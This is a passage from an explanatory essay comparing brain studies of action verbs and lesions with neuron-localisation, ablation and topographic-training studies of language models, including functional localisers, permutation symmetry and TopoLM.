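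Taylor, Evans and colleagues (2017), in *Dissociation between Semantic Representations for Motion and Action Verbs*, argue that Bedny's comparison didn't separate motion from action. The verbs with a lot of motion also described deliberate actions, while the verbs with little motion described states of mind. Taylor and colleagues therefore used four kinds of verb.

| | Visible motion | No visible motion |
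|---|---|---|
| Deliberate action | throwing, chopping | holding, ogling |
| No deliberate action | crumbling, flowing | hoping, desiring |

Taylor and colleagues tested six people who had had a stroke in the left hemisphere and 15 healthy people of similar age. In the most demanding task, participants judged which verbs were similar in meaning. Patients with damage to the posterior parietal and lateral occipitotemporal cortex, which includes MT+, had selective difficulty with motion verbs. Patients with damage further forward had difficulty with verbs for motionless actions such as "holding". They conclude that understanding motion verbs and understanding action verbs require different parts of the brain.

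This is a double dissociation, but the lesions locate it only roughly. Three patients had damage towards the front, two had damage towards the back, and one had both. One patient in the front group had damage mainly in the lower frontal lobe, outside the motor and premotor cortex. Both patients in the back group also had slight damage to the primary motor or premotor cortex. Another patient's scan was hard to interpret, so the researchers placed her in the front group partly because of her symptoms, which included weakness and difficulty speaking. The study therefore supports a difference between the front and back of the left hemisphere more clearly than a role for the motor cortex.

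A larger study by Solène Kalénine and colleagues, published in 2010, provides better evidence about the temporal region itself. They asked 43 people with left-hemisphere strokes to match action verbs to gestures. People with damage to the left posterior middle temporal gyrus tended to do worse. This suggests that people need the region to match words with actions, but it doesn't settle whether the region represents motion, because the gestures involved both motion and deliberate action.

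The name "visual region" may be misleading. In the experiment that compared three tasks, the posterior temporal region was one of the places where activity for action words overlapped with activity during movement. A scan that picks out areas active during movement therefore includes part of the supposed alternative to the motor system.

### Do people need the motor system to understand action words?

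In Pulvermüller's account, a child often hears "kick" while kicking or about to kick, so the neurons that respond to the sound and the neurons that control the leg are active together. Connections between neurons that are active together become stronger, and eventually the word activates the whole circuit, including its motor part. On this view, the motor activity is part of the word's meaning. It should occur quickly and without effort, in the motor areas for the relevant body part. According to other embodied accounts, people understand an action word by simulating the action. Vittorio Gallese and George Lakoff make the stronger claim that the concept is itself activity in the sensorimotor system.

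Behavioural experiments provide some support. *Sentential Context Modulates the Involvement of the Motor Cortex* describes experiments in which people moved their hand towards or away from their body faster if a sentence described movement in the same direction, such as opening or closing a drawer. Similarly, turning a knob helped people read sentences that implied the same rotation. These effects of direction would be hard to explain if words and movements used entirely separate systems.

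Amodal accounts, which hold that concepts are abstract and don't consist of sensory or motor activity, can still explain all the results above. Bradford Mahon and Caramazza have argued that activity can spread from an abstract concept to the motor system, just as it can spread from a word's meaning to its sound. A dog that has learned that a bell means food may salivate when it hears the bell, but it doesn't need to salivate to recognise the sound. Motor activity could likewise be fast, automatic and specific to a body part without contributing to understanding a word. Early motor activity is therefore compatible with an amodal account, as long as activity spreads quickly enough from the concept to the motor system.

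Supporters of embodied accounts have replied with evidence from patients. Taylor and colleagues cite studies in which people with Parkinson's disease, motor neurone disease or a stroke affecting motor areas had particular difficulty with action words. Parkinson's is especially useful to study because it reduces the input that frontal motor areas receive from deeper structures, and medication can partly restore this input. In a study of ten patients, a briefly shown word that normally speeds up recognition of a verb helped them less when they were off medication. Because the study compared the same patients on and off medication, it avoids many of the problems of comparing patients with healthy people.

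But Parkinson's and its treatment also affect functions other than movement. Da Silva and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of action words in Parkinson's and concluded that few had tested the embodied account adequately. Many compared verbs with nouns, so a general difficulty with harder words could explain the results. Some asked patients to think of a verb that went with a given word, which also requires choosing among many possible answers. In one such study, patients with electrodes implanted deep in the brain made more errors when the alternatives competed strongly, but only while the electrodes were switched on.

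Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that some other patients with damage to motor areas have no difficulty with action verbs. Similarly, some patients can recognise actions they can no longer perform. People therefore don't need every part of the motor system to understand every action verb, which refutes the strongest embodied accounts. Weaker accounts could still be right, since a patient might rely on other information, such as how the action looks, and might have lost details that a simple test doesn't measure.

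Tomasino and Rumiati (2013) argue in *At the Mercy of Strategies* that whether the motor activity appears depends on the strategy people use, not on the type of word. Their best evidence comes from mental rotation, in which people imagine an object turning. In one experiment, participants either turned a block shape by hand or watched an electric motor turn it, and then imagined the same thing. The left primary motor cortex became more active when they imagined turning the shape by hand. The task was the same in both conditions, so the strategy must have caused the difference in activity.

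If the same is true of language, action words should activate the motor cortex when people happen to imagine the movement, and other words might activate it too. Tomasino and Rumiati cite reports of sensorimotor activity for concrete words unrelated to movement, and even for meaningless strings that sound like words. These reports are hard to explain if the activity is part of an action word's meaning. However, imagining a movement can still be a strategy that helps people understand words. Somebody deciding whether "stir" is more like "whisk" or "shake" might answer better by imagining the movements.

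Many researchers now defend a position between the two accounts, in which people have abstract concepts but also use sensory and motor information when it helps. This position fits the varying results better than either extreme, but it is harder to test because it fits whether or not an experiment finds motor activity. To test it, researchers would have to predict in advance which tasks need motor information. They could then inhibit the arm and leg areas in turn and test the same people on arm and leg verbs. If the motor cortex contributes to meaning, inhibiting each area should impair the matching verbs, and only in the tasks predicted to need motor information.

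### Recordings from inside the brain

Electrodes implanted in the brain can show whether the same neurons respond to an action and to the word for it. In 2020, Tyson Aflalo and colleagues recorded single neurons in the posterior parietal cortex of people with paralysed limbs. The participants read action verbs such as "grasp" and watched videos of the same actions from different viewpoints. Some neurons responded selectively to an action both when participants read the verb and when they watched the video.

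Some neurons responded to an action from every viewpoint, while others responded to it only from certain viewpoints. The verbs activated a portion of both groups, so the match between words and videos wasn't limited to abstract neurons. Aflalo and colleagues suggest that a verb activates a sample of the reader's visual experience with the action. Their control experiments indicated that neither visual imagery nor an association learned during the experiment explained the result.

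This is some of the most direct evidence that words and observed actions share neurons. The neurons matched the words to actions that the participants saw, which favours an embodied account in which words draw on perception over one in which they draw on motor commands. But the evidence is correlational, so the activity could spread to these neurons after the participant has understood the word, and disrupting them might not affect understanding.

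Nearby parietal areas seem to represent what an action does to an object. In *Decoding the physics of observed actions in the human brain*, people in an fMRI scanner watched videos of actions such as breaking a stick or squashing a bottle, and animations of a circle dividing or being compressed. Researchers could decode the type of effect across the videos and animations from activity patterns in the anterior inferior parietal lobe, so this area represents the effect independently of the object and of how the body moves. The participants read no words, so the study can't show whether verbs such as "break" and "squash" activate the same patterns.

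In 2024, Mohsen Jamali and colleagues recorded single neurons in the left prefrontal cortex while people listened to sentences. A minority of these neurons responded selectively to words from particular categories of meaning, including actions. The area is well in front of the motor cortex, so the selectivity for action words doesn't come from neurons that directly control movement. The neurons also responded differently to words that sound alike but have different meanings, so they weren't just responding to sounds.

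Grammatical class may be easier to detect in the frontal lobe too. *Brain Treebank* (Wang, Yaari and colleagues, 2024) recorded from 1,688 electrodes in ten people with epilepsy, aged 4 to 19, as they watched films. They heard more than 223,000 words in total, each labelled with its grammatical class. A linear decoder distinguished nouns from verbs best in the frontal lobe, where its performance peaked about 400 milliseconds after the word began.

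The films provide far more words than a typical experiment, but the researchers couldn't choose which words occurred or when. Nouns and verbs tend to appear at different positions in a sentence, and position alone changed the activity at many electrodes. Words such as "run" may also coincide with movement on the screen. The decoder grouped action verbs with all other verbs, so its performance shows where brain activity differs between nouns and verbs, but not whether any of that difference is related to actions.

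## Where the comparison with brain localisation holds and where it fails

Researchers have applied several brain-mapping methods to language models, with mixed results. In the most convincing experiment, small groups of neurons mattered much more for one kind of task than for others, as regions of the brain often do. But in most networks a neuron's position within its layer is arbitrary, so an ordinary language model has no counterpart to the body map in the motor cortex. The mapping studies didn't look for representations of actions, so their main use here is to show how reliable the methods are on networks.

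### A functional localiser for language models

Neuroscientists find a person's language areas with a functional localiser, because anatomy varies too much between people for a standard map to work. They scan the person reading sentences and strings of made-up words, and pick out the places that respond more to the sentences. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) adapted this method to language models.

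Researchers start with two sets of texts, such as 160 sentences and 160 strings of made-up words, each 12 words long. They run the model on every text and record the activation of each unit at the last token. A unit is usually one entry in the residual stream after a given layer. They take the absolute value of each activation, because a strongly negative one is also a response, and then compare the two sets with a t-test for each unit:

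$$t = \frac{m_S - m_N}{\sqrt{s_S^2/n_S + s_N^2/n_N}}$$

Here $m$ is the unit's mean response, $s$ its standard deviation and $n$ the number of texts, for sentences ($S$) and non-words ($N$). The 1% of units with the highest $t$ count as the language units. The researchers then set these units to zero and compare the damage with the effect of zeroing the same number of other units.

AlKhamissi and colleagues found language units in 18 models. Zeroing these units harmed language performance more than zeroing other units did, and the language units' activations predicted brain activity better than those of random units. EPFL, the Swiss university behind much of this work, compares zeroing the language units to a stroke that severely impairs language but leaves other abilities intact. However, zeroing the units that localisers had picked out for mathematical or social reasoning lowered scores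 in only some models.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, suggest a simpler explanation for the language results. Some outlier units have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and storing their values less precisely can ruin a model's performance. If the localiser picks out these units, zeroing them harms language as part of a general loss of performance. Zeroing can cause general damage even without outliers.

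The t-test gives some protection against selecting units just because their activations are large. Suppose a unit has a mean response of 1.2 to sentences and 1.0 to non-words, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for each. With 160 texts in each set, $t$ is about 3.6. For a unit whose activations are all 20 times as large, the difference in means is 4 and the standard deviation is 10, so $t$ is again 3.6. But the test can still select an outlier, a unit with unusually large activations, if it responds differently to sentences and non-words. A random 1% of units has only a 1% chance of including that outlier. A few outliers among the language units could therefore explain why zeroing the language units does more damage than zeroing random units.

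### Tests on social reasoning and mathematics

A stricter test, reported in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), produced a largely negative result. It used 11 language models and five models that also accept images. To find social units, the researchers compared ten stories about a person with a false belief with ten about a photograph that no longer matched the facts. To find mathematical units, they compared hard sums with easy ones. They then zeroed the top 1% of units, a random 1% or the least active 1%.

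Zeroing the top units did not lower accuracy significantly more than zeroing the control units on any of the six benchmarks. On one set of mathematical problems, zeroing the least active units lowered accuracy the most. On all three social benchmarks, zeroing the mathematical units lowered accuracy more than zeroing the social units.

The design of the localisers may be partly responsible. Comparing hard sums with easy ones cancels out whatever the model uses for both, so a unit that it needs for every sum could get a low score. Each set also had only ten stories, so the units that truly differ may not stand out from the about 1% that would show a difference at the 1% significance level by chance.

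*On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) used 1,400 texts and found a small effect. Across 20 models, zeroing the social units lowered performance on tests of reasoning about other minds by 0.25 on the scale of the paper's statistical model. This was only 0.06 more than the effect of zeroing the least responsive units, so about three-quarters of the damage wasn't specific to the social units. Zeroing the social units also made the models worse at keeping track of objects in a text, which suggests that some of them have a more general role.

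### Units for grammatical agreement

Localisers have worked better for grammar. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) studied 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models, using 1,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences for each phenomenon. Running the localiser separately on each half of the sentence pairs produced two sets of units that overlapped by 63% to 95%, depending on the phenomenon.

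They also checked whether the localiser was just picking out unusual units. They randomly labelled half of a set of grammatical sentences "ungrammatical" and ran the localiser again on two halves of this data. The overlap fell to about 1%, which is what two random sets would share. Outliers therefore don't explain the consistent results, although some of the selected units could still be outliers.

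Zeroing the units for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on it by 7.6% on average, compared with 1.7% for random units. The drop was also larger than for random units when the researchers replaced activations with their averages instead of zeroing them, which answers part of the objection to zeroing. But the effect varied from 20.9% in a Gemma model to 0.8% in a DeepSeek model, so the method doesn't work equally well in every model.

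Agreement is the matching of one word's form to another's, as in "the keys are", "these men" and "she hurt herself". Each of these three kinds of agreement shared 15% to 23% of its units with the other two, but only 6% to 8% with phenomena that don't involve agreement. In some other linguistic categories, such as quantifiers, the members shared hardly any units with each other. The localiser can therefore test whether the members of a category that people find natural also share units in the model. This would be a useful test for action verbs if the comparison sets were matched for grammar and topic.

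### Neurons chosen by their effects

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, avoided several of these problems by choosing neurons for their estimated effect on the answer. They used pairs of problems that differ slightly, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". For each neuron $i$ inside an MLP block, they computed

$$A_i = (z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}})\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}$$

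where $z_i$ is the neuron's activation and $L$ is the difference between the model's scores for the two answers. The result approximates the effect of patching the neuron from one problem into the other. A neuron gets a high score only if it responds differently to the two problems and the answer depends on that difference.

The researchers did this for 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They sorted the tasks into four groups, each corresponding to a different network in the human brain. The top 0.1% of neurons for two tasks overlapped by 12.9% on average if the tasks were in the same group, and by 3.0% if they weren't. Then, while a model did one task, they replaced the activations of another task's top neurons with values from the alternative version of the problem, and measured the drop in accuracy.

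| Neurons chosen for | Drop on other tasks in the same group | Drop on tasks in other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning (mathematics, logic, code) | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This supports the comparison with brain lesions much better than the verb-neuron study, in which Saki Norouzi and colleagues disabled the neurons for all their word classes at once. However, some tasks in a group are nearly the same, such as sums written in digits and sums written in words, which raises the figures in the middle column. Han and colleagues also assigned tasks to brain networks partly by judgement, because many of these tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner.

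Tasks in the same group may overlap simply because they share vocabulary. To test this, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2, which can process the words but can't do the reasoning tasks, and found only the division between language and everything else. They also found that similar wording didn't fully explain the overlaps in the larger models.

Hanna and colleagues had found less separation in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For each of ten tasks, they looked for the smallest set of connections, or circuit, that could do the task nearly as well as the full model. Each circuit typically contained a few per cent of the model's connections or less. The median overlap was 0.15 between circuits for two grammatical tasks and 0.11 between a circuit for a grammatical task and one for another kind of task, so there was no single language circuit. But a circuit for one grammatical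 task did better on other grammatical tasks than on the rest. It is unclear why the two studies' results differ, because they used different models and tasks, and one compared neurons while the other compared connections.

The choice of units might also explain why Han and colleagues found clearer separation than the localiser studies did. Most of those studies picked units from the residual stream, whose axes are arbitrary, and the neurons inside an MLP block are less arbitrary units.

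Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, used another method from fMRI research to find groups of neurons that tend to be active together. Disabling some groups that contained less than 2% of a model's neurons seriously impaired the model. But a general loss of ability doesn't show that a group has a specific function. The groups were also harder to reproduce in larger models. Across four kinds of text, groups from individual samples matched the ten general templates 2,716 times in GPT-2, 648 times in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and 19 times in a 6-billion-parameter ChatGLM model. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely and that short texts don't provide enough data to separate them.

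### Lesions in a microprocessor

Even a perfectly selective lesion can mislead. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied neuroscience methods to a simulated computer chip running games such as Donkey Kong and Space Invaders. Engineers already know how the chip works, so the researchers could check their conclusions. They disabled one transistor at a time and recorded which games still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped every game. Some of the others were needed for only one game.

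The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that are not specific to any game. By the usual logic of lesion studies, however, a transistor that only Donkey Kong needs, out of the three games tested, is a "Donkey Kong transistor", even though a fourth game might have needed it too. Selectivity is always relative to the tasks tested, so a neuron that matters for verbs but not for nouns, adjectives or adverbs could have a function that has little to do with verbs.

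A selective lesion in a trained network is more likely to reveal something about the task than one in a chip. The chip is general-purpose hardware, and the differences between Donkey Kong and Space Invaders are mostly in the games' code. A neural network's weights store what it learned in training, so removing a component also removes some of the program.

Lesions can also show that a part is necessary without showing how it works. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* imagines a neuropsychologist who studies a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She finds that those with a faulty display all have damage to the video card. She correctly concludes that the display needs the card, but she still doesn't know how the card produces a picture. Researchers who zeroed the path channels in a Sokoban agent would have been in the same position if they hadn't also examined the weights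 that extend a route.

### Changing a fact somewhere else

Researchers often test whether they have found the right component by changing it and checking that the model's behaviour changes as expected. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues showed that this test is weaker than it seems. They used causal tracing, a kind of activation patching, to measure how much each layer contributes to recalling a fact. They then edited the weights of different layers to make the model give a new answer. A layer's measured contribution didn't predict how well editing it worked.

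*Does Localization Inform Editing?* also points out that a successful edit doesn't show that edits work better where the localisation is stronger, that the edit had to be in that place, or that no other place would have been better. The result is less surprising given that the residual stream is a sum. Several layers, whether or not they normally supply the information, can add a correction that later layers will use.

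The same caution applies to steering an agent's actions. Adding the tool-call vector to Qwen3-8B shows that later layers respond to it, but the best place to add a vector may not be where the model forms its decision. Similarly, stimulating a nerve in the arm with an electrical pulse can reliably move a finger, even though the arm doesn't contain the plan to move it.

### Reordering the neurons in a layer

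A researcher can put the hidden neurons of an MLP block in any order without changing what the network does. Leaving out a final constant, the block computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b)$$

where $W_1$ contains the weights into the hidden neurons, $W_2$ the weights out of them, $b$ a constant for each neuron, and $\sigma$ is a function that acts on each neuron separately. If the researcher moves every neuron's incoming weights, constant and outgoing weights together, the block adds up the same terms in a different order. For a reordering matrix $P$,

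$$W_2 P^{\top}\sigma(P W_1 x + P b) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b)$$

Suppose two hidden neurons have activations of 3 and 5 and outgoing weights of 2 and −1. Their combined output is 3 × 2 + 5 × (−1) = 1. Swapping the neurons along with their weights gives 5 × (−1) + 3 × 2, which is also 1. Each MLP block in Llama-3-8B has 14,336 hidden neurons, and the number of possible orders has more than 53,000 digits. Every order gives the same outputs, apart from tiny rounding errors.

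The same argument applies to attention heads within a layer and to convolutional channels, so the placement of channel 55 next to channel 56 in the maze network is arbitrary. The argument doesn't apply to the order of the layers, the positions of tokens, or the squares within a channel's grid. "Layer 24, last position" is therefore a real location in Qwen3-8B, and so is the cheese's position within channel 55 of the maze network.

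The evidence for specialised neurons still holds, because a neuron's weights identify it and ablating it has the same effect wherever it appears in the list. Han and colleagues found the neurons for different kinds of reasoning mixed together in the same middle and late layers, which is still a form of specialisation. But similar neurons can't be said to form a region or a map unless something gives their positions meaning.

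Position matters in cortex because longer connections take up more space and use more energy, so a brain benefits from keeping neurons that work together close to one another. If neurons could be moved without cutting any of their connections, the brain might still compute much the same things, apart from changes in timing. The motor cortex also has to send commands to particular muscles through the spinal cord. A robot policy has fixed outputs for its arm and gripper, but the hidden neurons that determine those outputs can be in any order.

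### Giving a language model a map

Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, made position matter in a language model by adding a spatial cost to its training. They arranged the 784 outputs of each attention and MLP layer on a 28-by-28 grid. The positions were random and different for each layer, because otherwise the model could have satisfied the spatial cost by copying the same pattern from layer to layer. During training, the model had to predict the next token while also keeping this cost low:

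$$SL = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 - \text{corr}(r, d)\bigr)$$

Here $r$ lists the correlation between the activations of each pair of units, and $d$ lists the inverse of the distance between them. The loss is low when nearby units are active together and distant units are not. The researchers computed it only in small neighbourhoods to save time.

Suppose units A, B and C stand in a row. The correlation is 0.6 between A and B, 0.6 between B and C, and 0.2 between A and C. The inverse distances for these pairs are 1, 1 and 0.5, which match the pattern of correlations perfectly, so the cost is 0. If B and C swap places, the inverse distances become 0.5, 1 and 1. The model's output stays the same, but the cost that training tries to reduce rises to 0.75.

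The researchers then compared responses to verbs and nouns. They measured clustering with Moran's I, which is close to 1 when neighbouring units have similar preferences and close to 0 when there is no spatial pattern. Because fMRI combines the activity of many neurons, they also blurred the model's activations in a similar way.

| | Individual units | After blurring |
|---|---|---|
| TopoLM | 0.48 | 0.81 |
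| Same design without the spatial cost | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Human brain (fMRI) | – | 0.96 |

TopoLM formed clusters of units that preferred verbs and clusters that preferred nouns. Some clustering was inevitable because training rewarded it, but training used no verb or noun labels. The last column shows that blurring raised the clustering in the ordinary model from 0.11 to 0.60, although its units had no meaningful positions. A smooth fMRI map can therefore exaggerate how clustered the underlying neurons are.

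A model can also have a smooth map without having groups of units that respond to verbs. Rathi and colleagues ran the same tests on Topoformer-BERT, an earlier model that uses local connections to encourage spatial organisation. Its maps were at least as smooth, but few of its units responded significantly differently to nouns and verbs. The two models differ in size and training, so the comparison doesn't show which spatial rule is more like the brain's.

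TopoLM's spatial organisation modestly reduced its performance on some measures. It scored 71% on a grammar benchmark, compared with 76% for the ordinary model, although it did slightly better on a set of other language tasks. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct next token was about 10% lower. The spatial penalty is only a substitute for a penalty on wiring length, since TopoLM's connections have no length and any unit can influence any unit in the next layer.

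Each layer of TopoLM has its own map, whereas the cortex is a continuous sheet. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) addresses this by mapping all the layers of a model that processes images, sound and text onto one sheet. The model developed separate regions for faces, scenes, objects and written words. None of these regions is for movement, and it would be hard to look for a motor map in a model that doesn't control a body.

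Specialised neurons therefore don't have to be clustered together. Han and colleagues found them in models with no spatial or energy constraints, and suggest, but didn't test, that using separate neurons stops different computations from interfering with one another. The models learned from text written by people, so they aren't completely independent evidence about how intelligent systems tend to be organised. But the results suggest that specialisation doesn't require energy or wiring constraints, although a spatial constraint seems necessary for specialised units to cluster, at least in transformers.

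### Damage, recovery and differences between individuals

A stroke follows the blood supply, so it can damage several neighbouring areas as well as connections that pass through them. A researcher can choose exactly what an ablation removes, then undo it and run the same input again. Han and colleagues tested all 2,070 ordered pairs of their tasks, which no study of patients could do. However, the result of an ablation can depend on whether the researcher substitutes zero, an average or a value copied from another run, an arbitrary choice that doesn't arise with a brain lesion.

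Lesions and ablations also differ in how the damaged system can recover. Doctors usually test a patient after the brain has had time to adjust. Early damage can have surprisingly little effect, as in the person who moved normally after strokes around birth. Han and colleagues mention people who had a whole hemisphere removed early in life to treat epilepsy and developed close to normal cognitive abilities. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it runs, so it can't relearn a lost function and can compensate only through mechanisms that training has already created, such as backup heads.

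A patient who shows no deficit after a stroke may have relied on the damaged tissue and then recovered, whereas a network that performs normally after an ablation already had another way to do the task on those inputs. To study recovery in a network, researchers would have to train the damaged model further and then look for the function again. If the function returned in other neurons, that would be a closer parallel to stroke recovery than anything in the ablation studies.

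Networks also differ from one another more than human brains do, which makes them harder to compare. Brains vary in detail, and some people process language mainly in the right hemisphere, but the broad layout is similar enough for neuroscientists to compare the same region across people. Separately trained language models have no such shared layout. The order of their neurons is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect neuron 500 in one model to resemble neuron 500 in another.

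Researchers can still compare how tasks relate to each other. If arithmetic and code share neurons in one model, they can check whether the two also share neurons in another. Han and colleagues found that these patterns of overlap were similar across their six models, with an average rank correlation of 0.70. The Sokoban networks also developed similar path channels in separate training runs. Unlike a brain, a trained model can be copied exactly, so a neuron found in one copy of Llama-3-8B has the same role in every other copy.

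### Access to causes

Researchers can intervene much more precisely in a network than in a human brain. Hanna and colleagues point out that causal evidence in humans comes mainly from brain damage or from magnetic stimulation, which is coarse. Optogenetics, which uses light to control selected neurons, is more precise, but scientists use it to gather such evidence only in other animals. Surgeons can stimulate the brain directly, but only where a patient needs an operation.

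Much of the evidence for localisation in humans therefore comes from recordings. Neuroscientists identify the language network, for example, mainly through fMRI, and Hanna and colleagues cite critics who think the field relies too heavily on this evidence. By the same standard, any unit in a language model that responds more to sentences than to non-words would count as part of its language network. The failures of the social and mathematical localisers show how risky that standard can be, although they don't show that the brain's localisers are wrong. Brain tissue is organised so that neighbouring neurons have similar roles, so activity in one place may be a better guide to the effects of damage there than it is in a language model.

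Recordings can also pick up signals in places that don't help cause the behaviour, which may be true of some movement signals found across the mouse brain. In an artificial network, researchers can patch each such signal to test whether it affects behaviour. Han and colleagues also suggest using language models to study how one specialised system sends information to another, which is difficult in people because no scanner is precise enough in both space and time.

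### Words for movements without a body

A text-only language model has never moved, so reading "kick" can't reactivate an experience of kicking. But it could still have picked up from text some of the distinctions it would have learned from having a body. TopoLM is an example. In 2014, Rachel Moseley and Friedemann Pulvermüller reported that some brain areas responded differently to concrete verbs and concrete nouns, but not to abstract ones. When Rathi and colleagues gave TopoLM the same words, its clustering was 0.80 for concrete words and 0.23 for abstract ones. The ordinary model used for comparison showed almost no difference (0.11 and 0.12).

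TopoLM learned only from text, so the contrast between concrete and abstract words is not enough to show that movement experience shapes the brain's response to verbs. But TopoLM has no motor areas, so it doesn't explain why a verb would activate those areas in particular. Rathi and colleagues also didn't compare words for the face, arm and leg. Even if these words formed three clusters, that could be because of the topics they usually occur with.

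The decision to call a tool is a closer parallel, because a tool call is something the model does. Asking Qwen3-8B to "write" a function leads to more activity along the tool-call vector than asking it to "discuss" one. But "write" is a command in these prompts, whereas people in the brain studies often just read the words. A fairer test would ask the model to translate a story in which a clerk writes to a file, while a file-writing tool is available. If activity along the vector rose without causing a call, that would resemble motor activation in a person who is reading. Researchers could then remove that activity and see if the translation got worse, to test whether the model needs it to understand the verb.

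A robot policy is a better model of Pulvermüller's theory, because it is trained on instructions paired with the movements they describe, and neurons linked to a word such as "slow" can affect the arm's speed. But in designs like π0.5, the part that produces movements takes input from the part that processes language, and information doesn't flow back during a run. Any activity that a word causes in the movement part therefore comes after the model has processed the word and can't contribute to understanding it, much as Mahon and Caramazza propose for people. OpenVLA processes words and movements in the same transformer, so it would be a better model for testing whether action representations contribute to understanding.
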